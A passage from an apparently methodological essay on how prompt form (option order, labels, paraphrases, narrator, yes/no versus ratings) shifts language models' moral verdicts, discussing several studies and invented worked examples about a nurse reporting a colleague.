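| Leans to "report", strongly drawn to the first option | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Leans to "report", unaffected by order | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
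| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly torn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models again show that an average of 0.5 can hide whether answers vary within each form or between forms. Only the pull distinguishes the two models. If a model always picks the first option, its answers may not depend on the case at all.

A strong pull also limits how large a stance can appear. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the sizes of the stance and the pull cannot add up to more than 1. A model with a pull of 0.6 cannot show a stance above 0.4, so its weak stance on the nurse might reflect either a weak view or a strong view masked by the effect of position. The sizes also depend on adding the two parts as probabilities. Adding them as log-odds would give different numbers, but with two orders the verdict would always be the same.

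### Why sampling cannot replace reordering

Tahmasebi and Weber prove that sampling one version of a prompt, however many times, cannot replace sampling other versions. Their proof constructs two hypothetical models that both give every answer a score of zero in the original version. In all other versions, one model gives the maximum score to one answer, and the other gives it to a different answer. The two models have different averages, but nobody who uses only the original version can tell them apart.

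In the nurse example, suppose two models each answer "report" half the time when that option comes first. When it comes second, one model always answers "report" and the other always answers "do not report". Averaged over both orders, their rates of answering "report" are 0.75 and 0.25, which give opposite verdicts. A researcher who always lists "report" first sees the same even split from both models, however many chains they sample. If the two models are equally likely, the researcher's guess about the order-averaged verdict will be wrong half the time. The theorem concerns only the average over orders, not what the nurse should do.

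Long lists have too many orders to try them all, but a random selection can come close. Let $S$ be a set of orders drawn at random. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the average over $S$ and the average over all orders is at most this fraction of the original variation between orders:

$$\frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|G|/\delta)}{|S|}}$$

The number of orders needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of $|G|$. Ten options have 3.6 million possible orders, but with a $\delta$ of 0.05, about 515 random orders are enough to guarantee a gap of no more than half the original variation. For four options the formula gives 176, more than the 24 orders that exist, so the guarantee is no use for short lists.

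The formula requires so many orders because a single set of them has to work for every model, every question and every way of scoring the answers. Someone who wants one verdict on one question can sample orders at random, and the number needed need not grow with the number of possible orders. But if the average is close to a tie, a small error can change the verdict.

Tahmasebi and Weber also tested whether a vote over the same number of runs is more accurate when each run uses a rewritten prompt. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the tallest of 11 people from ten comparisons of height. It was right 51 percent of the time on a single run and 79 percent with a vote over 16 runs of the same prompt. The vote was right 99 percent of the time when each of the 16 runs used a different version, with the comparisons shuffled and "taller than" sometimes changed to "shorter than". On the science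 questions, where only the order of the options changed, voting across different orders was 2.6 points more accurate than voting on the original order.

Rewriting did not always help. Across 98 combinations of model, task and size in problems about networks, it was statistically significantly better than repeated sampling in 24 and significantly worse in three. All three losses were on the task of deciding whether a small network contained a closed loop. The models tended to answer "yes" even when there was no loop, however the network was written down. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single run was right 76 percent of the time, a vote over repeated runs 69 percent, and a vote over rewritten versions 65 percent. Averaging over versions, like voting, keeps any bias that all the versions share, such as a tendency to favor the affirmative verdict.

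### Balance and agreement with people

Averaging over the order of the options cancels the effect of position, because each option appears equally often in each place. Whether this gives a better judgment depends on what remains after that effect is removed. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade texts by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description. They put the scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each place. A model with no preference for position would choose each place 20 percent of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place and GPT-OSS-120B chose all five places nearly equally often.

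Xu and colleagues then tested whether averaging grades over the ten orders matched human ratings better than averaging over ten runs in one fixed order. Reordering improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and never clearly reduced it. The gains came mainly from the strongly biased models. The correlation rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B and by about 0.02 for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, and for the models that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement.

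Order can have a large effect on individual decisions even when its average effect is modest. In the same study, reordering the scores changed which of several responses ranked best on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

### Order and labels in moral dilemmas

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows how a model's preference for one position can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg re-examined a study by Takemoto, who had given models thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which kill different people. The software that generated the dilemmas had not balanced the two cases. When the groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group about three quarters of the time. When they differed in species or age, it spared pets over people, and old people over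 young people, at about the same rate. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to hold all three preferences.

Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all the apparent preferences of one model, Llama 2 7B. With the new labels, it almost always chose "(B)" or refused to choose.

Oh and Demberg then generated new dilemmas in which each kind of person was equally likely to appear in Case 1 or Case 2. One version of OLMo, an open research model, chose "Case 2" in 99 percent of 50,000 dilemmas. Like the imaginary model that always picks the first option, it chose almost entirely by position, so most of its measured preferences came out near zero. Larger models, including GPT-4, still showed some preferences, but many of these preferences differed from those in the original study. Balancing a collection in this way removes the effect of position from the average preferences,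 but not from the answer to any single dilemma, because each dilemma still appears in only one order.

Oh and Demberg gave four models the same dilemmas in several forms to see how individual verdicts change. The table shows the percentage of valid verdicts that differed from those on the original form.

| Model | Labels swapped, descriptions left in place | Descriptions swapped, labels left in place | "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" |
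|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65 | 52 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 78 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 43 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37 | 19 | 20 |

Mistral changed its verdict far more often when the descriptions moved, which fits a preference for a place in the list. Oh and Demberg conclude instead that it prefers a particular label, but a model that always chose the same label would have changed its verdict in both of the first two columns. For Llama 3.1 70B, swapping only the labels had the larger effect, perhaps because a list that starts with "Case 2" is unusual. Labels and places can evidently influence a model separately.

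Some of these changes are due to chance, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Adding a row of symbols between the instructions and the dilemma changed about 11 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts. The model gave the same verdict in all 16 forms on only 12.6 percent of dilemmas, but this is less damning than it seems. If each of the other 15 forms independently changed 11 percent of verdicts, as the row of symbols did, the figure would still be only about 17 percent.

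Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but their control suggests a narrower reading. When one case killed people and the other spared everyone, the models chose well across the different forms. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions. The smaller of their two models changed its answer after reordering 72 percent of the time when it was least sure which of its top two options was right, and almost never when it was most sure. Position therefore seems to matter most when nothing else favors one option, as in an evenly balanced moral dilemma.

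Newer models are much less sensitive to order on questions with known answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer in each of the four positions on a broad set of exam questions. When the models reasoned briefly before answering in English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points across positions. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. But in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points. Exam questions are also an easier test than dilemmas, because a model that can identify the right answer has a reason to choose it in any position.

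### The choices that remain

With two options and equal weight on both orders, a researcher still has to decide how to assign the labels. The researcher can keep "A" on whichever option comes first, or combine both orders with both ways of assigning the labels, which gives four forms. Swapping "A" and "B" is a symmetry like reordering, so equal weights are natural there too. But there is no similar argument for choosing "A" and "B" over "Case 1" and "Case 2", and in Oh and Demberg's test, switching between these pairs of labels alone changed a fifth of the largest model's verdicts.

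The researcher must also decide how to combine the answers from the different orders. Suppose the probability of "report" is 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Averaging gives 0.6, so the verdict is "report". Taking a majority verdict within each order first gives one "report" and one "do not report", which is a tie.

Order averaging also doesn't correct for the effect of wording, so it gave opposite verdicts for the two wordings in the invented table of answers to the nurse question. In that table, the pull of position is 0.35 under both wordings, but the stance is 0.25 under the first and −0.05 under the second.

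## Averaging over paraphrases

Order averaging can still give the nurse opposite answers under different wordings, so the obvious next step is to average over wordings too. The arithmetic is just as easy, but someone has to choose which wordings to include and how much weight to give each.

### The marginal action likelihood

Scherrer and colleagues gave the method a formal definition in 2023. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be a set of question forms that all mean the same thing, and let $P(a\mid z(x))$ be the probability that the model picks action $a$ when question $x$ appears in form $z$. The marginal action likelihood is

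$$P(a\mid \mathcal{Z}(x))=\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}P(a\mid z(x))\,p(z)$$

The numbers $p(z)$ are the form weights, which add up to 1. The result is the chance that the model picks the action if we draw a form at random according to those weights. For example, the nurse's average of 0.55 comes from giving each of the four forms a weight of one quarter.

The three templates in their survey asked the model to give a letter, state its chosen action in words, or answer yes or no to a comparison of the two actions. The researchers collected ten answers per form for each ambiguous scenario and five for each clear-cut one, which gave more than 61,000 answers per model across the 1,367 scenarios. They weighted the templates equally and entered 0.5 whenever a form produced no valid answer. The description of each scenario stayed the same in all six forms, so the survey averaged over ways of asking for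 an answer but not over ways of describing the scenario, although the definition covers both.

Scherrer and colleagues measure uncertainty within a form (QF-E) and consistency between forms (QF-C) with entropy, written $H$, which is 0 when a model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it splits evenly between two. If $P_z$ is the distribution of verdicts under form $z$ and $\bar P$ is the equal-weight average over forms, then

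$$\text{QF-E}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}H(P_z),\qquad \text{QF-C}=1-\left[H(\bar P)-\text{QF-E}\right]$$

They write the bracket as the average distance between each form's verdicts and the overall average, which gives the same number. A model scores 1 on both if its *p* is 0.5 in every form, and 0 on both if its *p* is 1 in half of the forms and 0 in the rest.

Scherrer and colleagues used the two measures to explain why some small models seemed uncertain even about clear-cut cases. Three old OpenAI models were confident within each question form but switched verdicts between forms. Small models from Google and from BigScience, an open research project, were uncertain in every form.

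Verdicts can disagree even when the consistency score is high. The four forms in the nurse table have a QF-C of 0.89, well above Scherrer and colleagues' threshold of 0.6, yet the model favors "report" on two forms and "do not report" on the other two. The score compares probabilities, and 0.45 is fairly close to 0.65, even though a majority rule turns them into opposite verdicts.

Researchers still use the method. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied it to 22 models with the same three templates, both option orders and ten repetitions, for a total of 60 answers per scenario. They describe the resulting number as invariant to question form, which is true only in the sense that it doesn't depend on which of the six forms someone uses. It still depends on the choice of those six and on weighting them equally.

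### Why wordings have no natural weights

Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must choose $p(z)$, and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. A natural distribution over question forms would require a model of how a typical user asks questions.

Unlike the orders of a list, the paraphrases of the nurse's question can't all be written down, because anyone can add a clause, swap a word or start the story somewhere else. An average that gives every wording equal weight therefore covers only the wordings that somebody happened to write.

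Suppose a researcher writes two families of wordings for the same act. One uses the language of misconduct ("falsified a timesheet", "faked a timesheet", "forged the hours on a timesheet"), and the model answers "report" with probability 0.7 for each wording. The other describes the act more gently ("put down a shift that was really spent with a sick child"), and the probability is 0.2. The average depends on how many wordings of each family the researcher wrote.

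| How the researcher sets the weights | Total weight on misconduct wordings | Average *p* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per family | 0.5 | 0.45 | do not report |
| Equal weight per wording, four misconduct and one gentle | 0.8 | 0.60 | report |
| Equal weight per wording, three misconduct and two gentle | 0.6 | 0.50 | tie |
| Equal weight per wording, one misconduct and four gentle | 0.2 | 0.30 | do not report |

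The model is the same in every row. Adding paraphrases with three more synonyms for "falsified" changes the verdict, even though the researcher has learned nothing new about the model or the nurse.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in 1889. If you draw a chord at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? If "at random" means picking two points on the rim, the answer is one third. If it means picking a distance from the center along a radius, the answer is one half. If it means picking the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle, the answer is one quarter. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and the puzzle doesn't specify which method to use.

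The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer should stay the same when someone shifts or resizes the circle, and that only a probability of one half meets this condition. Symmetry also justified the equal weights in order averaging. Wordings have no comparable symmetry, so this solution to Bertrand's puzzle doesn't work for them.

Voting theory offers a closer parallel. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that election rules should be "independent of clones", meaning that adding a candidate almost identical to one already running should not change which camp wins. Paraphrase averaging has a similar problem, except that the wordings act as voters, not candidates. Unlike a voter who agrees with four others, a wording that nearly copies four others does not deserve a full vote, so it is reasonable to require that adding a near-copy leave the verdict unchanged. Giving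 each wording equal weight violates this requirement, while giving each family of wordings equal weight meets it, provided that someone can say which wordings belong to the same family.

A program could draw that line by measuring how similar two wordings are and grouping those above some cutoff. For the five wordings in the second row of the table, the average is 0.60 if the cutoff is strict enough to make each wording its own family, or loose enough to put all five in one. Only a cutoff in between gives two families and an average of 0.45. The average therefore depends on the cutoff, which the researcher has to choose instead of the weights.

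Researchers make choices of this kind whenever they generate paraphrases by machine. For *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had an open model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and kept those that scored above 0.8 on a measure that rewards different words with the same meaning. They wanted to measure consistency, not to average verdicts, and the best of the 11 models they tested scored only 0.681 out of 1. An average over their paraphrases would have depended on how the open model tends to paraphrase and on the 0.8 cutoff.

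For a chatbot that advises the public, the best weight for each wording may be how often people use it. The average would then be the share of users the chatbot tells to report, which a company could estimate from its records. The paraphrases would have to resemble what users write. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Say It Another Way* that simple formatting changes rarely capture the variation in everyday language.

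However, weights based on use would partly reflect the sympathies of the people who ask, since a nurse who is fond of the colleague will probably choose gentle words. The verdict could also change because one phrase became fashionable, even if the case stayed the same. Such weights may be acceptable for forecasting what users will hear, but they are hard to defend for measuring the model's values.

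### What counts as the same question

Averaging over paraphrases, like averaging over option orders, makes sense only if every version has the same right answer. Anyone can check this for a reworded arithmetic problem, but checking it for a reworded moral question requires a judgment about what matters morally.

The two wordings in the invented nurse table show the difficulty. "Falsified a timesheet" implies an intention to deceive, while "claimed hours not worked" could describe an honest mistake. Someone who thinks intention is decisive would say the two wordings are different questions, and that a model is correct to favor reporting less under the second. Someone who thinks only the hospital's loss matters would call the difference in answers noise.

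*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a study of product recommendations, separates cosmetic rewordings, such as a synonym or a question recast as a command, from rewordings that add a constraint and so narrow what the buyer wants. Changing "a colleague" to "a co-worker" would be cosmetic, while "a colleague on a small night team" adds a fact and possibly a reason not to report. The distinction is less helpful with loaded words such as "falsified", which may add an accusation without adding the kind of constraint a buyer would.

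Sauter and Schirmer changed the context of 302 dilemmas in ways known to affect human judgment. They made the benefits of breaking a moral rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of the resulting shifts in model answers were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The 132 people they surveyed also shifted, by 8 to 12 points on average.

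Sauter and Schirmer treat these changes as morally relevant and do not average over them. This is easiest to accept for family, since many people think they owe more to their own child than to a stranger. But phrases like "terrified screams" were meant only to make the physical consequences more vivid, not to change them. People respond to vividness, but this does not settle whether they should, so another researcher could call the same edit a paraphrase and average out its effect.

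If two wordings differ in a way that matters, the average of their answers fits neither. For example, if a model would smuggle medicine for a stranger with probability 0.1 and for its user's child with probability 0.6, the average of 0.35 is bad advice in both cases.

### Changing the narrator

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each of their 2,939 forum posts in 11 ways. Three were surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, and adding an irrelevant detail. Two changed the viewpoint or framing. One of these retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?". The other six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers read 100 edited posts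 and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict.

Four models then chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. The table shows the percentage of the 129,156 verdicts that differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. The last column shows the percentage of original posts on which three runs of the same prompt did not all produce the same verdict.

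| Model | Surface edits | Changed viewpoint | Persuasive cue | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface edits as harmless because 7.5 percent lies within the range of the last column. That comparison makes the models look more consistent than they are, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a model gives its usual verdict 90 percent of the time and one other verdict otherwise, three runs fail to agree 27 percent of the time, but a new run differs from the majority of three only about 12 percent of the time. At that ratio, asking again without any edits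 would have changed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of verdicts, so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. Changing the viewpoint has an effect much too large to be chance by either comparison.

The cause of that larger effect is less clear. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows that repeated sampling can be too easy a baseline. Of 14 effects of targeted prompt edits that were distinguishable from the variation in repeated sampling, 12 were not distinguishable from the variation caused by ordinary paraphrasing, though the two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. A third-person retelling changes almost every sentence of a post, while a surface edit changes one, so the fair comparison would be with a thorough rewrite that keeps the original viewpoint.

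The first-person version is close to that comparison, because the original posts were already in the first person. It changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, while the third-person version changed 27.3 percent, so most of the "viewpoint" effect appeared without a change of narrator. Dropping the forum's language may have caused it, since "Am I the asshole?" carries a community's habits of judging. The instructions to the models may also have differed, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe them as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another.

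There is a good case for treating a change of narrator as noise, because most moral theories hold that whether an act was wrong does not depend on who describes it. Two nurses with the same problem should get the same advice even if one writes "I" and the other writes "a friend of mine". On this view, averaging over narrators removes an error.

The opposing argument is that a first-person account is testimony from an interested party, so a sensible judge wonders what the narrator has left out and may trust a detached account more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves describe a post in which the narrator questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. They replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which changed no facts about the tea but gave readers information about him. Three of the four models then went from blaming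 no one to blaming him.

The viewpoint edits made verdicts that blame only the narrator or only the other party less common, and verdicts that blame everyone or no one more common. If the models had been discounting self-serving testimony, a detached retelling should mostly have helped the narrator. The pattern looks more like a different style of judging than a correction for bias. The evidence therefore somewhat favors the view that these changes are noise, at least for these models, but it doesn't show that a narrator's identity is always irrelevant.

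Across all the edits, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0 percent of the time, while verdicts that the other party was at fault changed only 8.9 percent of the time. Fifty-eight percent of all changes switched between blaming the narrator and not blaming them. Form weights therefore matter most in cases with no clear culprit, which are probably the cases where people most want a second opinion.

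Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the procedure for judging the stories while keeping the stories the same. They asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate text that sets up the conversation. In a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, these structured procedures produced the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time, even though the position of the instructions is morally irrelevant. The sample exaggerates the instability because it contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and verdicts of that kind are stable. Even so, a researcher who averages over 50 paraphrases but always asks for the explanation last is relying on a single procedure.

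### Newer models and schools of ethics

Recent models seem steadier, though the difference from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results may be smaller than it appears. The five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* rarely changed their verdict on reworded pairs, but even a perfect score on ten pairs is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of such pairs. The scenarios were also written for the test and called for a yes or a no, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva used long, messy forum posts with five possible verdicts. If they had counted only changes in whether the narrator was to blame, the rate across all their edits would have fallen from 12.4 percent to about 7.

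In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum report a much bleaker figure. They tested whether a model stays consistent within one school of ethics: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; or virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. They wrote three prompt variants for each school in each of four scenarios. They then translated the replies of three small open models into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs of replies. The contradiction rate reached 78 percent for one scenario under deontology.

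That 78 percent is seven pairs out of nine. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent, and four of the 12 combinations of scenario and school had no conflicts. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one pair, the morality of a lie depended on motives and consequences in the first reply and on weighing honesty against harm in the second, which most readers would see as two versions of the same idea.

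A more serious problem is that the variants are different questions. In the scenario with the high rate, a mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One variant adds that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another adds that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second, so a model could answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other without contradicting itself. Each variant also adds an argument for one side, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe the variants as differing only in phrasing and framing. Their result is therefore better evidence that models respond to arguments in the prompt than that models cannot keep to a principle. Averaging over these variants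 would mostly measure which side's arguments the researchers included more often.

### Paraphrasing or asking again

A fixed number of answers can all come from one wording or be spread over several. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions with known answers, 400 from each of six collections covering mathematics, general knowledge, images and film reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered the questions, and the verdict was a majority vote over two, four or six answers. In one condition the model answered the same prompt each time, as in a self-consistency vote. In the other it first wrote paraphrases and then answered each of them once.

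Paraphrasing the question raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a single answer, while repeating the same question raised it by 0.9, a statistically significant difference. Paraphrasing cost more because writing the paraphrases took one extra call to the model, but it still gained about one and a half times as much accuracy per dollar.

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement among answers can help a vote only when the edits to the question preserve its meaning. Repeated answers disagreed on 22.8 percent of questions, and answers to paraphrases disagreed on 27.4 percent. Random typing errors made the answers disagree on 37.8 percent but improved accuracy by only 1.2 points.

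The advantage nearly disappeared in the strongest model Kozodoi and colleagues tried. On multilingual exam questions, voting over paraphrases raised Haiku's accuracy from 79.75 to 82.5 percent, but raised Claude Opus 4.5's only from 88.25 to 88.5 percent, a gain of one question out of 400. They also cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid answer matching and disappears when another model judges the replies. Kozodoi and colleagues respond that they used the same fixed matching procedure for every method they compared.

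None of the questions was a moral one, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about the nurse's dilemma. The likely reason for the gain could still apply, though. One wording may lead the model into a mistake that another wouldn't, so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake across paraphrases than across repeats of the same wording. But on an exam, a drop in accuracy against the answer key can reveal that edits have spoiled the questions. Typing errors, for example, lowered Opus's accuracy from 88.25 to 87 percent. When a paraphrase of the nurse's dilemma changes the verdict, we have no key to check whether the model made a mistake or the new wording changed what the nurse ought to do.

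## Yes or no, ratings, neutral options and free text

The averages discussed so far combine answers to different versions of a question, but the answer format stays the same. That format may be yes or no, a choice between labels, a rating, a neutral option or free text. If every version of the nurse question requires a yes or no, averaging the answers doesn't remove any effect of that requirement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the procedure for eliciting a verdict changed many verdicts on everyday conflicts. A much larger experiment has since traced where some of these changes come from.

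### What a "yes" can mean

If a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of reporting the colleague?", the answer may reflect a view about the case. It may also reflect a bias towards the word "yes", towards whichever option the prompt mentions first, or towards agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Asking "Do you oppose reporting the colleague?" as well can reveal a problem, because a model that gives the same answer to both questions has given no usable verdict, but it can't show which bias was responsible.

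In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed a set of questions to separate these pulls and applied them to 20 established dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person for others. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they allowed. The experiment took 1.35 million calls, each a new conversation at temperature 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

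Half of the yes-or-no questions use "approve" and half use "oppose". Within each half, the prompt mentions "yes" first in some versions and "no" first in others. With invented numbers for the nurse, the results might look like this:

| Question | Mentioned first | Share of "yes" | Share of verdicts for "report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of reporting? | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Do you oppose reporting? | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
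| Do you approve of reporting? | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do you oppose reporting? | no | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A "no" to the "oppose" question counts as "report". The average over the four rows is 0.6, which equals a stance of 0.2 on the scale used for option orders.

If only the stance mattered, the shares of "yes" on the two opposite questions would add up to 1. They add up to 0.4 when "yes" comes first and 0.8 when "no" comes first, so the differences from 1 are $d_{\text{yes}}=-0.6$ and $d_{\text{no}}=-0.2$. A pull towards a word affects both differences in the same way, while a pull towards a position reverses when the order does. Half the sum therefore gives the word pull, and half the difference gives the position pull:

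$$b_{\text{word}}=\tfrac12(d_{\text{yes}}+d_{\text{no}})=-0.4,\qquad b_{\text{position}}=\tfrac12(d_{\text{yes}}-d_{\text{no}})=-0.2$$

The minus signs mean that this model is drawn to the word "no" and to the option mentioned last.

A pull toward "yes" is still ambiguous, because it could be toward the word or toward the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with labels, as in "A for yes or B for no". The questions vary in whether they ask about approving or opposing, which letter means yes, and which answer comes first, which gives eight forms. Over all eight, each letter means "yes" half of the time and comes first half of the time, so the pulls toward a letter or position cancel. The model's stance cancels too, because half the questions ask about approving and half about opposing. If the model still gives the affirmative answer more than half of the time,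 it has a pull toward the affirmative verdict itself. The measure of this pull is twice the share of affirmative answers, minus 1.

### A bias that a balanced test would pass

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off had the largest bias on the ordinary test, which mentions "yes" first. Its shares of "yes" on opposite questions added up to 0.09 rather than 1, so it said "no" to almost everything. This bias of −0.91 was the sum of a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21. Its attachment to the affirmative verdict was close to zero. The exact sizes are uncertain because fewer than half of this model's matched sets of questions had a readable answer in every cell.

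Sonnet 4.5 tended to reject both questions, but this tendency disappeared when the letters A and B replaced the words. A lack of opinion would not explain that change, although a model with no opinion could honestly say that it neither approves nor opposes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, showed the reverse pattern. On the ordinary test, its total bias was −0.08 and its word pull was −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. With the labels A and B, its attachment to the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. Huang's figures imply that this model endorsed breaking the rule 57 percent of the time when the question used "approve" and 15 percent when it used "oppose". These percentages average over both orders and both ways of assigning the letters, so a researcher who balanced everything except the verb could find a majority for or against breaking the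 rule, depending on which verb they used.

The attachment also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. Claude Sonnet 5 had attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations, so the effect occurs in models from more than one company.

However, the near-zero result on the yes-or-no test is accurate for that format, where Luna shows almost no net pull. Either an aversion to the word "yes" offsets the attachment, or the attachment arises mainly when labels stand in for the words. In both cases, a good result in one format is little evidence of a good result in another. Giving "approve" and "oppose" equal weight in the average would cancel the attachment.

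The size of the attachment also depends on how the researcher words the opposite question. In a supplement, Huang replaced the switch from "approve" to "oppose" with a full question about the alternative. In the nurse example, this would mean asking something like "Should the nurse keep quiet?" instead of "Do you oppose reporting?" Luna's attachment fell from about +0.4 to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but a word pull of −0.29 appeared. For Sonnet 4.5, the same change strengthened the word pull from −0.70 to −0.85. These biases therefore depend on both the model and how the question is asked.

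Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others. With a thinking budget, Sonnet 4.5's total bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position bias but not the word bias. Luna's attachment fell to +0.32 with low reasoning and +0.22 with high, while its result on the ordinary test barely changed. A reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that a model will reason, since Sonnet 5 at low effort used no reasoning on 99 percent of calls.

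### Questions with "not" in them

Negation is a more ordinary way to reverse a question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a proposal to agree or disagree with. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The proposal was either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". They counted agreement with the first, or disagreement with the second, as endorsing the robbery.

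| Models | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

Pairs of models agreed with each other 73 percent of the time under "should" and 59 percent under "should not". Averaging the two versions would hide that negation shifted the groups' answers in different directions.

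Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reject both "he should" and "he should not", so the two sentences are not exact opposites. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but only one of the 198 replies that people read and classified expressed that position.

The method of counting endorsements is a bigger problem. Of 102 replies in the hand-checked sample that counted as endorsing the act, 39 did not endorse it, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed it. Averaged over all 16 models, the automatic count of endorsements rises from about 28 percent under "should" to 42 percent under "should not", while estimates based on the human classification fall from 34 to 26 percent. The hand-checked sample is small, but it suggests that much of the apparent swing came from the format.

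The prompt may have contributed, since it didn't specify what the model should agree or disagree with. A model that replied "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" may have been disagreeing with the robbery. The model also had to choose before explaining its answer. Reasoning beforehand seems to help. Across four framings of each proposal, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement was 0.47 for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

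### Ratings and the budget of calls

A rating avoids the words "yes" and "no". Huang asked models how acceptable each course of action was, and defined the stance $\theta$ as the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 24 rating forms combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings, two scale directions, and the two courses.

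Results still differed somewhat between forms, with a typical spread in $\theta$ of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. By comparison, the pulls in yes-or-no answers reached 0.9 in total. For the median configuration, about 90 percent of the variation across rating forms came from the form and 10 percent from repetition. In 40 percent of cases, every repeat of the same form gave the same rating, even at temperature 1. The wording and direction of the scale mattered most, and it hardly mattered whether the scale ended at 10 or 100.

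This affects how to spend a fixed number of calls. If a researcher draws $F$ forms at random from a large set and runs each $R$ times, the variance of the average is

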